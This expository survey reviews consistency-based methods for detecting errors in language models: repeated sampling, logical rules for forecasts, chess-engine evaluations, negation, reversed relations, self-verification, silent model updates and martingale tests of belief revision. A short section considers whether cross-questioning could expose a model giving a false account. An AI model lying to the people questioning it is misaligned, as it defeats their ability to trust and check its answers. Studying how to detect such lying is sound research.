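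Their program stores the token scores from earlier answers. As long as a new answer matches the words of a stored one, the program reuses those scores and only draws the next token, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also lowers the temperature for tokens that seem to repeat the question, so that the answers vary less in phrasing and share more text. Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities, but the researchers report speedups of up to three times without a loss of AUROC. The method requires control over how the model runs, so people who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use it.

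In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) check an answer with only one extra call. They ask the question normally, then ask it again with the beginning of the answer filled in, such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Both runs use a temperature of 0, so any difference comes from the added words. They tested this on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, with people judging whether the two answers agreed. Depending on the phrase and the dataset, 83% to 90% of correct answers stayed the same, compared with 33% to 48% of wrong ones. Phrases that expressed certainty worked about as well as those that expressed doubt.

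On one dataset, HotpotQA, only 34.5% of the original answers were correct. Flagging every answer that changed after "It must be" would catch 67% of the errors, and 88% of the flagged answers would be wrong. This yes-or-no signal has an AUROC of 0.75, which is respectable for a single extra call. But the precision is this high because the model is usually wrong. If only 5% of answers were wrong and they changed at the same rates, 17% of the flagged answers would be errors.

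Generating the context sentences for C3 also doesn't have to take much compute. On SimpleQA, sentences from the small open model Qwen3-8B gave an AUROC of 0.833, slightly above the 0.823 for GPT-4.1's sentences. Random snippets of web text, which take almost no compute, gave 0.801, only 0.009 better than repeating the question with no context.

Another option is to do the extra computation during training. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, train a small model to judge whether a document supports a claim. They penalise it during training if its judgement changes after machine translation of the text into French and back. The finished detector needs no extra calls, and it averaged 79.7% on 11 datasets, compared with 78.5% for the best earlier detector of this kind. However, the training requires labelled examples.

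### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often current models fail when they have to answer repeatedly. The benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change details like names or layout. The variants test the same skill but may have different answers, so the researchers graded each answer against a known correct one.

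They ran each prompt six times and calculated the chance that four of the six runs, drawn at random, would all be right. If a model is right five times out of six, that chance is only 1 in 3. A family's score is the product of the chances for its four prompts, which is the chance that all 16 drawn answers are right.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on the family score. If every try had an independent 3% chance of failing, the family score would be about 61%, but it is higher because failures cluster on certain prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. The benchmark overstates how often models fail on everyday questions because it includes only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

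The results also indicate how much a repeated-sampling check could find. The last two columns of the table are the differences between the published scores.

| Model | Right on a single try | All four tries right | Right and wrong tries mixed | All four tries wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

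Repeating a prompt to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would often produce both right and wrong answers, and the disagreement would reveal the error. With GPT-6.2 Astra, four answers to the same prompt would include both right and wrong ones on only 0.4% of prompts. On another 2.1%, all four would be wrong, and a consistency check could detect an error only if the answers differed.

Changing the details of a task exposes more errors than repeating the same question. For the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the four-prompt families with any failure, the model failed on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly in all six runs. But a tester without labels can't simply check whether the answers in a family match, because the correct answers may differ. The tester needs a rule for how the correct answers are related.

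Running the check at a lower reasoning setting wouldn't solve the problem either. At that setting, GPT-6.2 Astra gave both right and wrong answers on 7.2% of prompts. Suppose a tester flagged the full-reasoning answers to those prompts. Only 2.2% of all full-reasoning answers are wrong, so even if the flags caught every error, more than two-thirds of the flagged answers would be correct.

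## Asking logically related questions

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes any check based on repetition. Asking about a related fact can still expose the error, because the wrong answer may conflict with another of the model's answers. Suppose a model always says that a bridge opened in 1932, that its architect cut the ribbon at the opening, and that the architect died in 1930. At least one of these claims is wrong, and we can tell without knowing the correct dates.

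Fluri and colleagues ran their main test of such rules on chess programs, whose ratings of single positions people can't check.

### Chess positions that must have equal values

The engine Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The rules of chess guarantee that some pairs of positions have the same value:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change that player's prospects.
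- **Board transformation.** Without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter on a chessboard, so rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Mirrored position.** If White and Black exchange their positions, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the best move shouldn't change the rating, so the rating should stay about the same after the engine's own recommendation. Small changes are normal because less of the game remains uncertain, and the researchers didn't count them as failures.

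They took 400,000 positions from a database of games for each rule except board transformation. That rule needs positions without pawns, which are rare in master games, so they generated 200,000 at random. The table shows how often two ratings that should match differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
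| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale. It occurred in only 0.09% of the board transformations, but that is still about 180 positions. The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because that test takes the largest difference across several versions of each board, so a large difference is more likely.

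Some failures could lose a game. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

More computation reduced the number of failures, but slowly. Leela normally searched 400 positions before giving a rating. Searching eight times as many cut failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, or roughly 30% to 47% per doubling.

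A deliberate search found more large failures than random sampling did. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest differences and varies them to find worse ones. In a search of 1,600 positions, 0.09% of boards had differences above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random boards, a reported ninefold gain. One of two repeat runs reached 0.2%. The gain applied only to large failures, as random boards produced more differences above 0.05 (15.0% against 8.9%). A targeted search also can't estimate how often an engine errs in ordinary play, because it deliberately selects unusual positions.

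Stockfish, another engine that plays better than people, also broke all four rules. Its ratings use a different scale, so its failure rates don't show whether it is more consistent than Leela.

### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about future events. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 for 53% of GPT-3.5's pairs and 11% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 was also inconsistent on 16% of questions about values that can only rise or only fall over time. For example, its predictions for the men's 100-metre record sometimes got slower in later years.

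The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was much smaller on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(B) × P(A given B). Strong violations fell only from 69% to 59%. The researchers suggest that complicated checks may keep finding errors as models improve. That may be true, but these percentages exaggerate the contrast because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of only 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation.

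For bail decisions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects and then made each record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. They attribute this fairly low rate to the small number of facts in each record, which lets a model apply a simple rule. A model that consistently applied an unjust rule would still pass this check.

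### Rules for probabilities

Four rules cover most checks on forecasts:

- **Negation.** The chances that a bill passes and that it doesn't pass add up to 1.
- **Implication.** A candidate who wins by at least 5 points also wins by at least 1 point, so the first event can't be more likely than the second.
- **And/or.** P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). If the chance of rain is 60% on Saturday and 30% on Sunday, and 20% on both, then the chance of rain on at least one day must be 70%.
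- **Conditional.** P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). If a bill has a 40% chance of leaving committee and a 50% chance of becoming law once it does, the chance of both is 20%.

These rules compare forecasts made at the same moment, while forecasts revised as news arrives have to satisfy other rules as well.

The simplest way to score a violation is to measure how far the numbers are from satisfying the rule, but this treats very different mistakes as equal. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, and another gives 89% and 1%. Both totals miss 100% by 10 points. The first forecaster's answers imply chances of 50% and 40% for the event, which are fairly close. The second's imply 89% and 99%, or odds of about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1. Someone insuring against the event not happening would set a premium eleven times as high at 89% as at 99%.

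### The arbitrage score

Paleka and colleagues score a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. In their setup, a hypothetical market maker posts the forecasts as prices. A trader who moves an event's price from f to p earns ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't, where a negative number is a loss. Let a be the forecast that the event happens and b the forecast that it doesn't.

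1. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1.
2. If the event happens, the trader earns ln(p/a) on the first price and ln(p/(1 − b)) on the second, for a total of ln(p²/(a(1 − b))).
3. If it doesn't happen, the total is ln((1 − p)²/((1 − a)b)).
4. The first total rises with p and the second falls, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal. This gives p = √(a(1 − b)) / (√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).
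5. Putting this p into either total gives the score:

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, which add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.010. For 0.89 and 0.01, the roots are 0.939 and 0.033, the sum is 0.972, and V is about 0.057, more than five times as high. Paleka and colleagues count a failure when V reaches 0.01, which gives the 110% threshold in the opening section. When forecasts are near 0 or 1, much smaller gaps can reach 0.01. Forecasts of 96% and 1%, which miss 100% by only 3 points, also score 0.010.

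Their second score asks whether sampling noise could explain the contradiction. Suppose a forecaster runs a simulation of the world n times and reports the share of runs in which an event happens. Even a perfect simulation would then give slightly inconsistent forecasts, and the sum a + b would vary with a standard deviation of √((a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))/n). The score divides the gap by this quantity without the n, much as a radar tracker divides an innovation by its expected size:

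v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The two examples score 0.14 and 0.30. The researchers set the threshold at 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster with 400 runs. Both scores penalise errors near 0 and 1. Doubling a gap roughly doubles the noise score and quadruples the arbitrage score, so a few large contradictions can dominate an average of arbitrage scores.

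### Do consistent forecasters predict better?

To compare consistency with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues used questions that were settled between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. They took 242 from prediction markets and generated 1,000 from news articles, then used these to build groups of related questions for ten rules. They put each question separately to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested most of the models both with and without written reasoning.

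They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

The last two columns of the table give the correlation between a forecaster's average arbitrage score and its Brier score. A correlation near 1 means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The third column shows whether someone who answers 50% to everything would pass.

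| Rule | Correct forecasts satisfy | Always 50% | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equal forecasts for the same event | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
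| Or | P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same with three events | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of B | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
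| All ten | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional rules predicted accuracy best. One likely reason is that they detect excessive caution. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten rules but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three rules this forecaster fails have the highest correlations. The pattern is weaker on the market questions, where the "but" rule has a correlation of only 0.20, though this rises to 0.67 with the noise score.

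The individual correlations are uncertain because they come from at most 14 forecasters, several of which share a model. The researchers left out forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25. With 14 independent points, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.53 or below −0.53 about 5% of the time. General ability also explains part of the relationship, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The error rate on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The consistency noise score, averaged over all ten rules, had somewhat stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

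These correlations can help someone choose between forecasters, but they don't locate mistakes. Each point is one forecaster's average over many questions, so they don't show that a forecaster's inconsistent answers are less accurate than its consistent ones. Even when three forecasts violate a conditional rule, any of the three could be wrong.

### Replications with current models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar relationship in 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges. The 14 questions covered every combination of four ranges, each asked in a separate session. They then computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee with total bets of one unit. This measure differs from the arbitrage score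 above because the prices stay fixed.

The profit is also the smallest error that could explain the contradiction, meaning at least one of the forecasts must be off by that much or more. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either. The first two add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points below the third. Splitting that gap evenly across the three forecasts gives 1.1 points each, so at least one must be off by at least 1.1 points.

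The average profit ranged from 0.002 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so in a typical set of 14 forecasts from the Mistral model, at least one was off by about 20 points. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in consistency but only 32 in accuracy, because how a stock does the next day is mostly luck. The study covers only one kind of forecast, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect the Brier scores.

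GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs for 95% of questions, so repeated sampling would have missed most of its contradictions. Adding the sentence "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or telling the model that the user's gut feeling was about 70% made its forecasts less consistent. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. Testers should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, because a model that sees them together can adjust its answers to fit.

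This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reached a seemingly conflicting result, finding excellent consistency in most of the models it tested. Its rules compared possible outcomes of a single event that exclude or imply one another, and a model that sees those outcomes together can easily give them consistent probabilities.

### Forcing forecasts to agree

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, making them more consistent might improve their accuracy. Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by prompting it to write down the opposite question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and those of Bayes' rule from 59% to 69%. Each increase amounts to only about five questions, so the increases are weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign that the benefit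 spread to other rules.

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that asks GPT-4o mini a question and some related ones, then replaces the answers with the prices the trader would choose. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

The reason may be that the trader's profit is guaranteed only for the pair of forecasts, while a user usually cares about one of the two questions. In the example with forecasts of 50% and 60%, the trader moves the first to 44.9% and the second to 55.1%. If the event happens, the first forecast gets worse and the second gets better, for a combined gain of only 0.010.

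Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, point out that even the smallest correction that makes two forecasts consistent can worsen one that was exactly right, so they revise forecasts using the reasoning behind them. They used GPT-5.1 with a web search to answer about 1,600 questions, plus related questions for each. Its forecasts were often far from consistent, with a root-mean-square gap of about 22 points on negation pairs, though a minority of large gaps can raise that figure a lot. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, along with the reasoning for each, and revise them. The table shows how much this model and several alternatives changed the Brier score relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

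| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% |
| Without training for consistency | −9.7% |
| With ten forecasts of the same question instead of related ones | −8.9% |
| Average of ten forecasts, no further model | −6.6% |
| Smallest correction that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
| Without the written reasoning | −2.7% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% |

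The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. In the second and third rows, accuracy improved just as much as with the full method without any training for consistency, and almost as much without related questions, so most of the gain came from reading several lines of reasoning. The full method also removed more than 80% of the inconsistency by each measure, which is useful to someone who has to act on several forecasts at once.

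Training a model to be more accurate can also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. They rewarded only accuracy and calibration, but the model's forecasts also became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' tests.

### Facts with "not" in the question

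Logical rules also apply to factual questions. "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" can't have the same answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on such pairs in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, using six benchmarks of facts, logic and pictures. When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

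These violations are real errors, but they are weak evidence of whether the model knows the fact. A model that answers "Madrid" to both questions is wrong only on the second, while one that answers "Barcelona" to both is wrong only on the first. Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident in the original answer. Confident answers tend to be right more often, so a repeated answer could be a sign that the model has the fact right. The study tested only facts that the models got right, so its results can't confirm this or rule it out.

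The yes/no questions "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" and "Is it false that Madrid is the capital of Spain?" form a complement pair, meaning that exactly one of the two claims is true. A model that answers yes to both or no to both has made a mistake. However, a model that answers both questions wrong still passes the check, and a second model may give the same wrong answers.

### Reversed relations

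If Ana's husband is Ben, then Ben's wife is Ana, but language models often learn such a fact in only one direction, a failure called the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), researchers taught a small Llama model 100 randomly matched couples or parent–child pairs, stated in one direction. It answered none of the reversed questions correctly. Extra training sentences that linked the two directions raised its accuracy to nearly 50%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) points out that it isn't clear whether such failures come from the order in which a model learned the words or from not understanding that "father" and "son" are opposite ends of one relation.

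When a model fails a reversed question, its first answer is often correct. It may be able to name Ben as Ana's husband but unable to retrieve the fact from Ben's name. If it replies "I don't know" to the reversed question, the two answers don't contradict each other, so the tester should count a contradiction only when the reversed answer names someone else.

The rule also needs a valid reverse of the original statement, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names doesn't always produce one. For example, if Ruth is Carl's mother, a model that names Dina as Ruth's child could be right, because Ruth may have more than one child. The check could instead ask "Is Carl one of Ruth's children?", since the answer must be yes if Ruth is his mother.

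### Asking a model to check its own answer

Another test asks a model a question, then asks in a new session whether the answer is correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) states formally that a consistent model never generates an answer that it would reject. Real models break this rule. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which tested ten models on 3,951 cases, Gemini 2.5, for instance, produced an example with a list of attributes, then denied that the example had all of them.

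*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) explains what a model's verdict on its own answer implies. If the model rejects the answer, either the answer or the verdict is wrong, but not both, so there must be an error. If the model accepts the answer, the answer and the verdict are both right or both wrong, so acceptance doesn't show whether there is an error.

The verdict alone is a weak detector. In Mi and colleagues' tests on one open model, it correctly classified 71% and 59% of answers on two sets of factual questions, and 65% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, did better on the factual sets (82% and 73%) and slightly worse on MMLU (64%). Mi and colleagues also trained a detector that combines a verdict with signals from inside the model, but training it requires labelled answers.

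The check works only if the model can recognise right answers that it can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied when this happens by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. All the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and they could still recognise it for longer once training moved on to other topics. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real events. They could neither recognise nor produce the answer for events with very little coverage, could only recognise it for events with more, and could do both for events with plenty. Self-checking is therefore most useful for facts with a moderate amount of coverage.

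The check can fail when a fact has changed. Davidson and colleagues replaced each invented answer with a new one and continued the training. The models then produced the new answer but, when asked about the old and new answers, accepted both. Asking such a model only about its own answer would not reveal the inconsistency. A tester can instead ask about two answers that cannot both be true, such as the current prime minister and the previous one, and flag the model if it accepts both.

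A second model can check the answers instead, but the model that answers best isn't always the best checker. On the hard questions in *UQ* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was better at judging answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the gap between judging and answering generally grew with a model's ability.

### Does cross-questioning expose a false account?

Lawyers and detectives ask a witness many related questions in the hope that a false story will contradict itself. They reason that true answers fit together automatically because they describe one world, while a liar has to work out what each invention implies. With 20 statements, there are 190 pairs to keep consistent. Fluri and colleagues mention that consistency checks might detect a lying model this way, but they state the premise as an assumption and don't test it.

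The first difficulty is that a language model's honest answers can contradict each other. GPT-5.1's forecasts were inconsistent even though its prompt asked for its best estimates. Suppose one account in ten is false, and each follow-up question independently has a 10% chance of exposing a contradiction in a false account and a 3% chance in an honest one. After ten questions, 65% of the false accounts and 26% of the honest ones contain a contradiction, so if the tester flags every account with a contradiction, only about 22% of the flagged accounts are false. After 30 questions, that share falls to 15%, because most honest accounts now contain a contradiction too. Counting contradictions would work better than flagging an account at the first one, but the tester would need to know the normal rate for honest answers.

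The questions themselves can also create contradictions. A user's hunch or an irrelevant remark about coffee can make forecasts less consistent, so a leading question could too. Asking each question in a separate session with neutral wording reduces this risk and keeps the model from seeing its earlier answers and matching them.

A false account can also be easy to maintain. Someone who moves every event of a real day from Monday to Tuesday has a complete, consistent story with almost no invention. Andrews and Sarkar give a similar example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% and so never contradicts itself, however many questions it answers. A lie is more likely to be hard to maintain if it changes one fact and leaves its consequences in place, such as a false date for a meeting whose minutes, travel bookings and attendance list all show the real one.

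Cross-examination in court often succeeds because it leads to a claim that other people can verify. If a witness claims to have been at the cinema, a lawyer can ask which film they saw and check the answer against the cinema's records. Those records serve as a label, and the related questions help by leading to a claim that has one.

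## Checking how beliefs change over time

Rules for related questions apply to answers that a model gives at one moment. Answers from different weeks are harder to compare, because two different answers to the same question can both be right. The tester therefore has to find out why an answer changed before counting the change as an error.

| Cause | Example | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
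| The world changed | "Is the bridge open?" gets "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday, after the bridge closes | Put a date in the question: "Was the bridge open at noon on 3 March?" |
| New evidence arrived | The chance of a strike rises from 30% to 60% after the union calls a vote | Save the documents the model used and supply the same ones again |
| The model changed | After an update, the same dated question and documents get a different answer | Request a fixed version and log it with every answer |
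| Only the random draws changed | Two runs a minute apart give different answers | Ask several times on each date |

Many changes to a forecast are improvements, so a check that flags every revision would wrongly flag these as errors. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked an AI agent's forecasts while it researched 229 questions. The agent's average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.200 at the first recorded forecast to 0.160 at the last.

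To study the effect of evidence alone, a tester can give one model the same question with and without a news item. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) did this with 1,613 pairs of questions and news items in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* They gave the models the date in each prompt and told them to ignore anything later. They compared each revision with the change in the average human forecast on the website Metaculus. The six small open models matched the human direction (up, down or unchanged) on 22% to 35% of pairs, while random guessing would match on a third. The scoring was harsh because the models answered on a ten-point scale, while even a tiny human shift counted as a change. When the researchers asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched on 49%.

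### When the model changes under the same name

Logging the model version can be hard because a model's name may not identify a fixed version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an API. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document a name that stays tied to one fixed version, and only two publish which version a general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation but doesn't stop a company from changing the model.

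A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that companies may change the software or hardware that runs a model, or modify the model to block new attacks. If the API returns token probabilities, the paper's method can detect a change as small as a single step of extra training. Ordinary answers are weaker evidence of a change. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, and the version the model wrote the next day failed one. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the model, but a single failure could also be chance.

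Before attributing changed answers to an update, a tester should therefore compare repeated runs of the old version. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The closest earlier example he found is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which reported that answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If an update changes 9% of answers and the old version's answers already differed between runs on 7%, most of the apparent change is ordinary variation.

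The log should include settings, such as whether reasoning is on, as well as the version. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then looked for a shift towards self-interested or harmful answers. The answers shifted steadily as the harmful share of the advice grew when reasoning was off, but showed no shift until that share exceeded three-quarters when it was on.

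Once chance is ruled out, a simple measure of version drift is the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. *RADE* (2026) proposes this for outcomes such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A change may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests that someone should inspect. It also misses changes in the content of an answer when both versions answered.

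### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

If the model stays fixed and new evidence keeps arriving, its forecasts should change. A tester who can't judge the evidence can still check the pattern of the revisions. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 70% chance of passing but expects, on average, to say 80% next week. She already has a reason to say 80% now. A rational forecaster's revisions must therefore average zero, whatever the present forecast is. This is the martingale property. If b is the present forecast and Δ the next revision, it requires

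E[Δ | b] = 0 for every b.

Even when revisions average zero, their more likely direction can be predictable. A forecast of 80% that a rocket will launch on time might rise to 82% after a day without faults and drop to 0% after a serious one. For these revisions to average zero, the rise must happen about 97.6% of the time, because it is only 2 points and the drop is 80. A test that only counted upward and downward revisions would make this forecaster look biased, so a test has to use the size of the revisions.

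### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into one number. They collect many forecasts and fit a straight line that predicts each revision from the forecast before it. The score is the slope of the line:

M = Cov(Δ, b) / Var(b).

The covariance is E[Δb] − E[Δ]E[b]. If revisions average zero at every value of b, then E[Δ] is zero. E[Δb] is also zero, because at each value of b the average of Δb is b times zero. The covariance is therefore zero, and so is the slope. With a positive slope, high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if forecasts of 20% fall by 3 points on average and forecasts of 80% rise by 3, the slope is 6/60, or 0.1. With a negative slope, forecasts tend to move back towards the middle, as they would if the forecaster had overreacted earlier.

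The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of questions: future events, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. The researchers told the models to question their own view, told them to argue only for it, or gave them no special instruction. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

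With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and kind of question had a positive slope. The average slope was 0.037 for future events, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A slope of 0.037 means that a forecast 10 points higher than another rises by about 0.4 points more at the next step, and this effect can add up over many steps. All three negative slopes came from models told to argue only for their existing view, although that instruction should have increased entrenchment. In debates about future events, 12 of 18 slopes were negative, but none differed clearly from zero.

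Combinations with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, even after the researchers allowed for differences between models, instructions and kinds of question. For step-by-step forecasts of future events, a slope of 0 went with a Brier score just below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and a slope of 0.04 went with a worse score. He and colleagues conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy. The correlation is consistent with that, but weak reasoning could also cause both entrenchment and inaccuracy. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't show the link for paper reviews, where acceptance decisions are noisy.

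The positive slope could also come from how beliefs were measured. The judge's prompt contained all the reasoning steps at once, and instructed it to rate each step using only that step and the earlier ones. If later steps influenced the ratings anyway, each rating would already lean towards the next, which alone would make the slope positive. Suppose each rating includes a tenth of the next revision, and a perfect reasoner's revisions have half the variance of its forecasts. The slope would then be about 0.045, more than the average for future events. Two people's ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, but they followed the same procedure, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. Rating each step before revealing the next would prevent later steps from affecting the ratings.

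### Movement and uncertainty

Another test compares how far a forecast travels with how much the forecaster learns. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of the squared revisions, and uncertainty as b(1 − b), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They show that for a rational forecaster, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. For a revision from b to b′, the difference between the two is

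(b′ − b)² − [b(1 − b) − b′(1 − b′)] = (2b − 1)(b − b′).

Since b − b′ averages zero at every value of b, the right-hand side also averages zero. A forecaster's beliefs move too much if she keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain, and too little if she becomes certain with hardly any movement.

A perfect forecaster could easily produce a path whose movement exceeds its reduction in uncertainty. For example, a forecast that goes 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 has a movement of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.31, which is 24% higher than the reduction in uncertainty from 0.25 to 0. Suppose a clue moves a 50% forecast to 80% or 20% with equal probability. From 80%, the next clue settles the question as "yes" 60% of the time, and from 20%, it settles the question as "no" equally often. Otherwise, the forecast returns to 50%. Revisions then average zero at every point. The question is settled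 after two clues 60% of the time, with a movement of 0.13, and after four clues 24% of the time, with a movement of 0.31. The remaining paths are longer and have more movement. The average movement over all paths is 0.25, but 40% of them have a movement of at least 0.31.

A single path is strong evidence of irrationality only if it moves an extreme amount. In the working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove that if a forecast starts at 50% and ends in certainty, a rational forecaster's movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Reaching 2.69 would take about 30 swings between 50% and 80%. A single path can never move too little to be rational, because a forecast can rise in tiny steps as each day passes without the event that would send it to zero.

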